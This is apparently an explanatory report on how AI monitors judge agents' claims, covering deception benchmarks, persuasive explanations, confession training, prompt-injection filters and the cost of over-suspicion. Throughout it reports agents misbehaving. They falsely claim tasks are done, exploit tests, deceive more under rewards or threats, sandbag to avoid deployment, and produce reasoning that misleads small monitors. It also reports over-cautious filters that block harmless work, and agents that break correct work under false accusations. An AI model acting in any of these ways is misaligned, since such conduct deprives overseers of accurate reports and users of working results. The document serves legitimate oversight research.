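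AI companies now look for this behaviour in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on false claims to have completed a task, and reports this in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany each release. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on unverified claims from the subagents it delegates work to. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

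### When an agent has something to gain

An agent that reports honestly on routine work may not do so when it has an inducement to deceive. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 tasks, each in two versions with the same facts and tools. The neutral version had only routine requirements, while the other added a threat, a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflict between goals. Claude Fable 5 judged whether the agents had misrepresented the facts available to them, and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on a sample of 100 cases. The table gives the share of deceptive runs, averaged over nine models.

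| Kind of task | Neutral version | Version with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with new information along the way | 31% | 87% |

The coding figures count agents that exploited the tests as well as agents that wrote false reports. Grok 4.5's figure rose from 3% to nearly 100% on the long tasks. A monitor that weighted Grok's reports by its record on routine work would have trusted them almost completely on the long tasks, where they were worthless.

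A monitor that readily believes an agent's reports may make them less reliable, because it leaves a gap in the checking. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the system checks only that all the attachments are present and accepts the agent's claim about the status of its review. On the tool tasks, gaps like this made all nine models more deceptive.

Claude Opus 5, the only model that Xu and colleagues tested this way, deceived less often when they added more inducements. It deceived in 59% of cases with a single reward and in 19% with all four kinds of inducement, while its refusals rose from 24% to 57%. The combined inducements may have looked more obviously like an invitation to cheat. If so, a company that tests its agents with obvious temptations could underestimate how often they deceive in response to subtle ones.

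### Explanations that make wrong answers acceptable

An explanation can mislead a monitor without making any false claim about what the agent did. Cai and colleagues showed 14 vision-language models an image, a question and an answer, and asked them to rate the answer without an answer key, on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions were about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

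Each judge saw the same answers with and without explanations of 80 to 100 words, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. Some explanations were the reasoning the model had produced along with the answer, and others were plain justifications it wrote afterwards. The model also rewrote the reasoning as persuasive arguments, using 41 techniques.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
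|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations reduced how often wrong answers were rejected by 12.7 to 13.8 percentage points, about as much as deliberate persuasion did (12.5 points). Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric in the arguments did not correlate with how well they worked. A monitor that watched for manipulative language would miss most of this effect.

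The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. They became more willing to accept answers (the decision criterion dropped by 0.39 to 0.45), but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) didn't clearly change. A company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that its judges now accepted about 70% of wrong answers, up from 58%. Right and wrong answers came with the same kinds of explanation, so the judges had no reason to accept an answer more readily because it had one.

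When judges saw a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation.

Cai and colleagues used two controls to check that extra text alone wasn't responsible. Text that resembled an explanation but contained nothing specific made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to reject answers, including right ones. The judges evidently responded to whether an explanation supported the answer, but they seem to have been less sensitive to whether the image supported the explanation. They did use the images to some extent, since replacing them with blank ones reduced discriminability in 40 of 44 comparisons.

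Judges accepted more wrong answers when these came with persuasive explanations, even on questions the judges could usually answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, they got 93% right on their own. When Cai and colleagues gave them deliberately wrong answers to these questions, the judges rejected 84% without explanations and 77% with persuasive ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly by itself, but its rejection rate still fell by 6 points when the explanations were added.

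A mark on the image could have a similar effect. On a separate set of questions about photographs, plain explanations cut the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer cut it further, to 50%. The box appeared whether or not the answer was right, so it was only another claim, made visually.

Explanations did not make two of the judges accept more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and slightly more with one, apparently because the content of the explanations had little effect on it. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28% to between 34% and 39%, and it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because the explanations gave it specific statements to check against the image. But explanations made Luna more accepting on the separate set of photographs, so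 a company couldn't rely on it to resist them elsewhere. The eight open models were affected most, and their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The rates for the other four commercial models fell by between 4 and 13 points.

Cai and colleagues then added one of five short instructions to the prompts of ten judges. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with persuasive explanations alone. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. Warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them did less. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate of Gemma 3-12B by 23 points but lowered that of InternVL3.5-8B by one point, so a company would need to test any such instruction on its own monitor.

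### Should the monitor read the reasoning?

A monitor that watches an agent work may also see the agent's reasoning at each step. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that models judging web agents often accepted the agents' claims of progress when the screenshots contradicted them, and that warnings reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

An agent's reasoning can even lead a monitor to abandon a correct verdict. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer one kind of choice, such as an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles favoring the opposite choice. As training went on, the model increasingly broke the principles while producing reasoning that made its choices seem consistent with them.

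The original Llama 3 8B then served as the monitor, judging each answer once without the reasoning and once with it. In all five versions of the experiment, training increased the number of cases in which the monitor caught the violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. When Howe and Carroll used a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases. The danger may therefore be mainly in using small monitors, which companies often choose because they are fast and cheap.

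The reasoning in this experiment may have been an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. People also talk themselves into decisions with bad arguments, then sincerely repeat those arguments to a friend. So a monitor has to check whether the argument is sound as well as whether the reasoning is genuine.

Results like these support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from the monitor that approves its actions. But an agent's reasoning can reveal things that its actions don't. For example, the log is the same whether the agent forgot to run a test or avoided running it because it expected the test to fail.

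In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" in the letter, whatever their real length. A grader that counts badly might believe the labels, but the reasoning shows that the model hadn't verified them.

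As with comments in code, a monitor could judge the work first and read the reasoning afterwards. If the reasoning contained an admission, the monitor would flag the work. If it justified something the monitor had already flagged, the flag would stay until the monitor had checked the justification. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, this rule would have preserved the correct verdicts that the monitor abandoned.

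### Training models to confess

A company can also ask the agent whether it did anything wrong. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and then confesses therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the confession.

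*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats shouldn't simply lie again in its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. It could then deny having cheated and again fool the grader half the time. But cheating is usually easy to demonstrate, so an honest confession might convince the grader more often and earn more reward.

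An experiment with a weak grader supports this argument. OpenAI used a model that was bad at counting to grade both the main answers and the confessions in tasks like the letter. The agent learned to trick the grader in its main answers, for example with false word counts, so the grader became worse at detecting failures. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the agent admitted nearly all its failures.

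OpenAI also tested the confession model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all runs, as the definition suggests, the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 40% of runs, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those. Most of the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A monitor therefore can't treat a report of no violations as proof of good work, because an agent that wrongly believes its database fix works will sincerely report that nothing went wrong.

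Later tests compared confessions before and after training. Training made a model that had misbehaved more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective, instead of expressing uncertainty. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, so rewarding admissions doesn't seem to have produced many false ones.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and in some runs it gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, confessions on this test got worse by Barak and colleagues' measure. They describe most of the failures as borderline, because the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. But a monitor can't learn this motive from the answers themselves. A grader would also find this kind of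 admission the hardest to verify, so the argument for honest confessions is weakest here.

Barak and colleagues also gave monitors either the model's confession or its reasoning. The monitors often did worse with confessions than with reasoning, though confessions helped on some tests. Many of these tests measured whether monitors could tell that a hint or bias had influenced the model, which confessions are not designed to report. Because confessions follow a fixed format, they may also leave out misconduct that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could become more useful if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

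*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another way to train an honest reporter. Developers add a small set of extra weights to the model and switch them on only after it has finished its main task, so training the reporter can't change how the model does the task. With confessions, the same weights do the task and report on it, so training for honesty could in theory affect performance.

Agents also admit some failures without special training, and these admissions seem reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier argument that an admission of failure deserves more weight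 than a claim of success.

### Comparing the report with the result

A monitor that can inspect the result depends much less on the agent's honesty. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) rerun a benchmark's own grader on the output that an agent saved during the task. They do this instead of only comparing the agent's claim with the original score, because that score could be wrong. If the agent claimed success and the grader confirms a failure, they record a false claim. If the grader can't run, they leave the claim unconfirmed.

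On 97 professional tasks, this method found 17 false claims of success by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other three models in between. About half of Sonnet's false claims were milder overstatements, such as reporting that all checks had passed when the agent's own figures were below the required level. The other models' false claims nearly always involved a concrete defect, such as a missing file.

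Reading a transcript is much less reliable than inspecting the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five models, acting as judges, could detect false claims of success in customer-service tasks. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges relied on signs such as a confident closing message. A simple program that weighs how often particular words appear scored 0.83. Such a program could help a company choose which runs to inspect, but an agent could evade it by changing its wording.

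A model is better at detecting unfaithful reports if it checks them claim by claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the checkable claims and compare each one with the records of the work. It achieved a macro-F1 of 93%, an average score across faithful and unfaithful reports that penalises both misses and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

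Even a correct final state doesn't confirm everything in a report. Sediqin and colleagues traced where the agents' answers came from and found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced answers without any traceable computation in 49 of the 97 tasks. A grader that looked only at the output would accept such an answer if it was right. If the agent claimed to have calculated it, the monitor would need the log to discover that it hadn't.

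Sometimes the final state exists but the monitor can't examine it. Sediqin and colleagues excluded 11 of their original 108 tasks because the graders couldn't run offline. Of 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 56 remained unresolved because the records didn't show what state the work had been in. A company can prevent some of these gaps by saving the relevant files and system states before anyone changes them.

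Other work, such as legal advice or a medical assessment, leaves a document behind, but no program can test whether the judgement in it is sound. When Xu and colleagues added inducements, deception reached 73% to 74% in medical, legal and financial scenarios, compared with 37% in software engineering. They suggest that executable tests may explain the lower rate in software, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

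In some of these cases, the monitor can still compare the agent's statements with an outside source. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark in which customer-service agents may gain by denying people what they are owed. The benchmark checks the outcome in the state of the system, so an agent that claims to have issued a refund gets no credit unless the refund exists. The system's state doesn't show whether the agent told the customer the truth about the refund policy, so a judge compares the agent's words with the written policy and the customer's record.

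A review that finds nothing is harder to check. Suppose the shop asks an agent to read 200 customer messages and report any complaints about refunds, and it reports none. A careful review and a careless one leave the shop's systems in the same state. The monitor can tell from the log whether the agent opened every message, but not whether it recognised a complaint. The monitor could read 30 random messages itself. If 20 of the 200 contained complaints, it would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 15%, so a shop that had to catch every serious complaint would need a second full review.

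## What too much suspicion costs

Most of the claims a monitor reads are true. Rejecting a true claim wastes someone's time and can even lead an agent to break working software, so disbelieving every report is a bad way to avoid being fooled by false ones. A monitor is too suspicious if it gives true claims less weight than they deserve.

### Doubting claims and being ready to flag

Over-suspicion is easy to confuse with a low threshold for flagging, because both can lead a monitor to flag the same page. Suppose two monitors review the shop's order page, where the code looks suspicious but a comment says that the input is validated elsewhere. The shop has checked many such comments and found none meant to deceive, so the chance of a flaw is about 3%. The first monitor estimates 3% and flags the page anyway, because the shop wants to hear about any risk to customers' records above 2%. The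 second ignores the comment, estimates 17%, and flags the page because its threshold is 10%.

Both monitors raise the same flag, but only the second is over-suspicious. Because it ignores the comment, it would also estimate 17% for a page without one, when the right figure is 32%. No threshold would let it distinguish a fairly safe page from one that is ten times as risky. In signal detection terms, ignoring informative claims reduces discriminability (d′), while changing the flagging threshold shifts the decision criterion (c).

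Doubting every claim can be risky, because some claims are true alarms. In Liu and Gao's experiment, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true alarms it checked. A monitor that did the same could miss faults that someone had already reported.

Warning a model about misinformation can make it too suspicious. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how believable true and false claims about recent events were on a seven-point scale. After Gemini 2.5 Flash read a briefing on the persuasion tactics common in misinformation, its average rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating for false claims didn't fall, so it became worse at telling the two apart. When the briefing also included a note that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, the model told them apart better than it had with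 no briefing. GPT-4o mini got better at telling them apart with either version of the briefing.

### Ten thousand changes

When faults are rare, most of the flags raised by even a fairly accurate monitor are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 code changes are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad changes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones raises 585 flags, of which 15% are right. One that catches 95% and wrongly flags 20% raises 2,075 flags, of which under 5% are right. The second monitor catches five more bad changes and raises 1,485 more false alarms.

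The odds that a flag is right follow from Bayes' theorem:

odds that a flag is right = (bad changes / good changes) × (H / F)

where H and F are again the shares of bad and good changes that the monitor flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag, H/F, is 18 for the first monitor and 4.75 for the second. For half the flags to be right, it would have to be 99. A monitor that caught 90% of the faults could then wrongly flag only 0.9% of the good changes.

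The second monitor flags changes more readily than the first, but it is worse at telling good changes from bad ones (its d′ is 2.49, compared with 2.93). The middle row of the table shows how the first monitor would perform if its threshold were lowered until it also caught 95% of the faults, assuming the bell curves of signal detection theory.

| Monitor | Faults caught | Good changes flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
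|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15.4% |
| First, with a lower threshold | 95 | 990 | 1,085 | 8.8% |
| Second | 95 | 1,980 | 2,075 | 4.6% |

A third of the extra false alarms come from the monitor flagging more readily. The other 990 come from the monitor being worse at telling real problems from harmless cases, and they bring no benefit. Over-suspicion is one possible cause of that difficulty, since a monitor that ignores true assurances has less information.

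### The people who read the flags

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and observed that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the danger is. John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that people's trust should match what a system can do, since too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. A programmer who has read twenty wrong flags in a row may reasonably expect the next one to be wrong, even if it points to a real fault.

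*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* describes alarm fatigue, a familiar problem in hospitals, as a loss of sensitivity to alarms caused partly by false ones. In a survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped.

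The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have faced rates close to those in the example. Outsiders send them reports of possible security holes, and from 2019 the project paid for genuine ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine by early July and about a fifth were worthless text from AI models. The project ended the payments in February 2026.

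By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15% to 16% of reports were genuine and the worthless ones were no longer a problem. Many of the rest identified real bugs that weren't security holes. But the number of reports had doubled, so the workload was still unmanageable even though more of the work was worthwhile. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg describing unprecedented pressure on the team from more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed.

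People also work around a system that interrupts them too often. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had let their coding agents run any command beginning with "python" without approval. Others switch off the restrictions entirely, or approve commands they don't understand. A very strict approval system can therefore leave a company with less protection than a more lenient one.

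### When an agent acts on a wrong flag

A programmer can dismiss a wrong flag, but an AI agent may try to fix the supposed fault and damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 365 tasks in six fields. In each task, the agent either built something correct and verified it, or took over correct work with a record of why it was right. It then received a false accusation that this work had caused a later problem, with no suggested fix.

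The agent could not settle the matter because the facts that refuted the accusation were in a system it couldn't reach, though its files contained evidence that supported the work. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts. Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying a fixed set of later events, such as visits to a website, and counting how many failed.

The table shows six of the 14 models, all running in Anthropic's Claude Code.

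| Model | Accepts the accusation | Damages correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Some models damaged the work more often than they agreed that it was at fault. In 59% of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited evidence that the work was right. When an infrastructure leader blamed a website's certificate settings, GPT-5.6 Sol removed them even though it had recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that removing them would disable secure connections to the site. Three other models kept the settings and asked the certificate provider to check.

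Mao and colleagues compared several kinds of pressure, including urgency and supposed evidence. Authority did the most harm, with 36% of later events failing on average. A monitor that can block an agent's work may carry similar authority. Agents were also less likely to defend work with evidence if they had just finished it, which is when a code reviewer usually raises a flag. The average damage was about the same, though.

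If agents damaged good changes at Claude Sonnet 5's rate, the first monitor's 495 false alarms would lead to about 62 damaged changes, and the second monitor's 1,980 would lead to about 250. The second monitor would then do more damage than it prevented, unless the 95 problems it caught were much more serious than the damage it caused. The real rate is probably lower for ordinary flags, because an agent can check many of them against the code. Mao and colleagues deliberately chose accusations that the agent couldn't check.

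In tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, telling the agents to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%. Blocking irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be confessing falsely or overlooking evidence cut it to 11%. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so the results don't show whether agents with these defences would also resist correct ones.

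### A memory that is out of date

A model sometimes flags true claims as false because it trusts its own knowledge. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18, the model kept replying that it was 2024, the last year covered by its training data. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, but it called them fabrications and pointed out supposed signs of AI manipulation. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. When he turned it on, the model checked the headlines and accepted the date.

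Gemini had some reason to doubt the screenshots, since a user can forge them. More screenshots didn't help much because they all depended on Karpathy's honesty, but the search tool gave it a source he didn't control. Its worse mistake was being so sure of the year. People often use a model for a year or more after its training data ends, so it should expect the present to be later than that data.

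Two months later, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about the capture hours later, the answer began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and suggested that such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question better.

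ChatGPT gave the right answer two days later, after searching the web. Columbia Journalism Review considers it unlikely that OpenAI retrained the model in that time, and concludes that ChatGPT had been inconsistent about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". That apparently led the system to use less computing on the answer, so this suspicion may have prevented the check that would have answered the question.

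The same mistake can occur in code review. In June 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *FALSE BUG* that its AI reviewer had flagged a change for using the model name "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". The reviewer said that "Claude 4" didn't exist and that the program's requests would fail. Anthropic had released the model a month earlier, and one test request would have shown that the name worked.

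Models that grade answers can also put their memory ahead of the material they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped in a different reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The models often rejected answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement matched a model's own mistaken belief, its accuracy hardly changed, so the model could follow the instructions when it agreed with the reference.

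The replacement references were wrong, so the models were often right about the facts even though they graded badly. But a company's reference may differ from a model's memory because the facts have changed, and a grader that trusts its memory over the reference would then mark correct answers wrong.

The argument for putting perception first does not support a monitor trusting its memory in such cases. Most of what a language model remembers is what people wrote before a certain date, so it is old testimony. Hume's Indian prince, by contrast, relied on his own experience when he doubted reports of frost. If a new document contradicts the monitor's memory about something that changes, such as a software version or who holds an office, the monitor should look it up. It has better reason to rely on its memory for things that stay the same, such as why pasting a visitor's input into a query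 is dangerous.

### Filters that block harmless text

Many companies put a small filter in front of an agent to catch prompt injections in tool output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 such filters on output known to be harmless, produced by running the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks with no attack present. Individual filters flagged between 0% and 93% of it. One of them, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

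The table gives results for AgentDojo. The last column shows how many injections each filter caught when Liu set its threshold to flag only 1% of harmless output.

| Filter | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

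False alarms add up over a task. Tasks produced about 3.5 outputs on average, and one flag blocked the whole task, so a filter that flagged 30% of outputs blocked 69% of tasks. Testing the filter on ordinary writing wouldn't have revealed this, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages.

In these tests, the filters that blocked harmless output least often also caught the most attacks, so better protection didn't require more over-blocking. Liu found that filters worked best on text resembling their training data, and Horizon-Labs had trained its filter on tool output with planted instructions. All the attacks came from public benchmarks, so a determined attacker would probably get past these filters more often.

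Some defences respond to particular words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding one word common in attacks to a harmless request raised refusals by 40% to 50%, while adding other words did not. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with a defence called StruQ refused about 70% of harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including a sentence about ignoring differences in spacing when comparing two versions of a file. Programmers often use these words, so a code monitor with such a defence could lose much of the documentation it needs along with any false claims, as it would if every comment were deleted.

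### When erring towards suspicion pays

A missed fault can be far worse than a wasted hour, which is a good reason for a safety monitor to flag possible faults at a lower probability. The monitor should still estimate that probability accurately.

How low the threshold should be depends on the costs. Trębacz and colleagues propose that a flag is worth raising when its expected value is positive:

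value = P(correct) × loss avoided − cost of checking the flag − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a flag costs $40, a wrong flag costs another $50 in delay and distraction, and catching a fault saves $1,000. A flag from the first monitor is then worth about $72 on average. Lowering its threshold adds 500 flags, but only five of them are right. Each extra flag loses about $80 on average, so the shop should leave the threshold alone. If catching a fault saves $100,000 instead, each extra flag is worth about $910, and the shop should lower the threshold. The extra flags break even when catching a fault saves about $9,000.

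The calculation assumes that people read every flag with the same care. Suppose the shop's programmers can properly check only 600 flags. They can read everything the first monitor flags and find all 90 faults. If that monitor's threshold is lowered and they check 600 of its flags at random, they will find about 53. With the second monitor they will find about 27, even though it caught more faults than the first.

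Ranking the flags by risk would solve much of this problem. With the lower threshold, the programmers could start with the 585 flags that the monitor would have raised before, find the same 90 faults, and have time for a few more. Ranking helps less with the second monitor, because it is worse at identifying risky changes.

A company can also let its monitor be more suspicious if it makes false alarms less disruptive. In the typical batch that Trębacz and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor refused seven actions. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of them, and only three interrupted the user. If a monitor needlessly asks an agent to save a copy before deleting files, the mistake takes up a few seconds and some disk space. The shop could therefore let its monitor ask for a copy on fairly weak suspicion, but require much stronger evidence before the monitor tells an agent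 to remove a website's certificate settings.

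## Training and testing for calibrated scepticism

Calibrated scepticism means trusting each claim as much as its reliability warrants, and checking it when a check is worth the effort. A company needs a test for this habit before it can train a monitor to have it, because training tends to produce whatever the test rewards. For example, if the test contains only false assurances, a monitor that rejects everything will get the best score.

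### Building the test

The following design is a proposal. Researchers have used most of its parts, but in separate experiments.

The tester collects 100 pages like the shop's order page, each in a flawed version that never checks the order number and a repaired version that does. Each version appears three times: with no claim, with an assurance that line 12 makes the check, and with an alarm that nothing does. The assurance is false on the flawed version and true on the repaired one, and the alarm is the reverse. Each claim is worded identically on both versions, so the wording can't be why a monitor treats them differently.

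The monitor also judges each claim without seeing the code. Every claim appears equally often with flawed and sound pages, so the monitor should be right half the time. If it does better, the wording reveals the answer, which can easily happen if the tester writes the false claims separately and makes them longer or more confident. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models notice that a document is out of date when an official record has gaps, and uses a related baseline, the score a simple lookup in the same record would achieve. The models caught fewer outdated documents even when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. A good test should therefore include claims that are accurate but misleading, such as a genuine clean scan of a flawed page.

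Some items should include a correct claim about something the monitor gets wrong by itself. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a study of the habit of agreeing with users to please them, chose half its questions this way. It warns that a remedy for sycophancy can seem to work just because it makes a model stubborn.

### Scoring three monitors

Suppose three monitors take this test. One accepts claims, one flags every page, and one looks up the line that a claim mentions. The table shows how many of 100 pages each monitor flags.

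| Pages | Believes claims | Flags everything | Checks claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, no claim | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Flawed, false assurance | 25 | 100 | 90 |
| Flawed, true alarm | 99 | 100 | 92 |
| Sound, no claim | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Sound, true assurance | 1 | 100 | 8 |
| Sound, false alarm | 75 | 100 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 68% | 50% | 87% |

The second monitor scores perfectly on false assurances but does no better than chance over all six rows, so a tester who looked only at false assurances would rank it first.

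A tester who measured only discriminability (d′) would also miss the harm that claims do to the believing monitor. Its d′ is about 1.7 in all three conditions, but claims shift its decision criterion (c), which this report defines so that a lower value means a monitor accepts more readily. The criterion falls from 0 to −1.5 with an assurance, so the monitor accepts too readily, and rises to 1.5 with an alarm, so it flags too readily. The checking monitor's criterion stays close to 0, and its d′ rises from 1.7 to 2.7 with either kind of claim, because it can use even a false claim to decide where to look.

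Equal numbers of flawed and sound pages make a test efficient, but most real work is sound, so the tester can apply the rates from the test to a realistic mix. Suppose 5% of 10,000 changes are flawed, deceivers write one in five of the flawed changes, and 28% of flawed changes and 60% of sound ones carry the assurance, as in the earlier example. The last row uses the previous section's figures: $40 to look into a flag, another $50 if the flag is wrong, and $1,000 saved for each flaw caught. It also includes a cost of $2 for each claim the third monitor checks.

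| Outcome | Believes claims | Flags everything | Checks claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, of 500 | 323 | 500 | 414 |
| Deceivers' flaws caught, of 100 | 25 | 100 | 90 |
| Sound changes flagged, of 9,500 | 817 | 9,500 | 1,216 |
| Net value | $237,000 | −$375,000 | $276,000 |

The believing monitor looks much better here because most assurances are true, and it raises the fewest false alarms. A company that judged it by an ordinary month's work might be satisfied, even though the monitor misses three quarters of the deceivers' flaws. The company needs both tables, one to show how the monitor responds to each kind of claim and the other to show the consequences.

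### When the claim should win

In the test so far, a monitor that can read the code never needs to trust a written claim. The tester therefore has to make the direct evidence worse in steps to find out whether the monitor can trust a claim when it should.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, did this with photographs. As they increased the blur, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, fell from 85% to 65% when it was given only the image. When a contradictory text came with the image, the share of answers that matched the image fell from 47% to 3%. The model's reliance on the photograph fell much faster than the photograph's usefulness. But the experiment can't show whether that was a mistake, because the right choice depends on how reliable the text's author is.

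A monitor test should settle this by giving each writer a known accuracy rate. Suppose a monitor counts boxes correctly in 98% of clear photographs, 80% of slightly blurred ones and 65% of badly blurred ones. If it has to choose between its own count and a stock record that is right 90% of the time, it should choose its count when the photograph is clear and the record when it is blurred. If the record is right only 60% of the time, the monitor should choose its own count in all three cases. These percentages are averages, and the monitor may be surer of its count in one blurred photograph than in another.

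The tester should tell the monitor each writer's track record and check whether it defers more to the more reliable writers. It may not, since in Guo and colleagues' experiment with hints, two small models moved further towards the same suggested answer when told that its source was right 1% of the time than when told 5%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes varying a source's date and independence separately from how persuasively it is written. It also proposes counting how often a model switches answers when it shouldn't, since a model that switches more often may just have become easier to persuade.

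Who wrote a claim should matter much less when the monitor can check it. Once the monitor has read the line of code that a claim describes, the author's track record is nearly irrelevant. If the claim is about how another company's payment system behaves, that record may be the only evidence the monitor has. The test must include both claims the monitor can check and claims it can't. It must also allow a third answer, which is to escalate the change with a question about the missing fact. The monitor should get credit for escalating only when the available evidence doesn't settle the matter, because otherwise it could score well by escalating everything.

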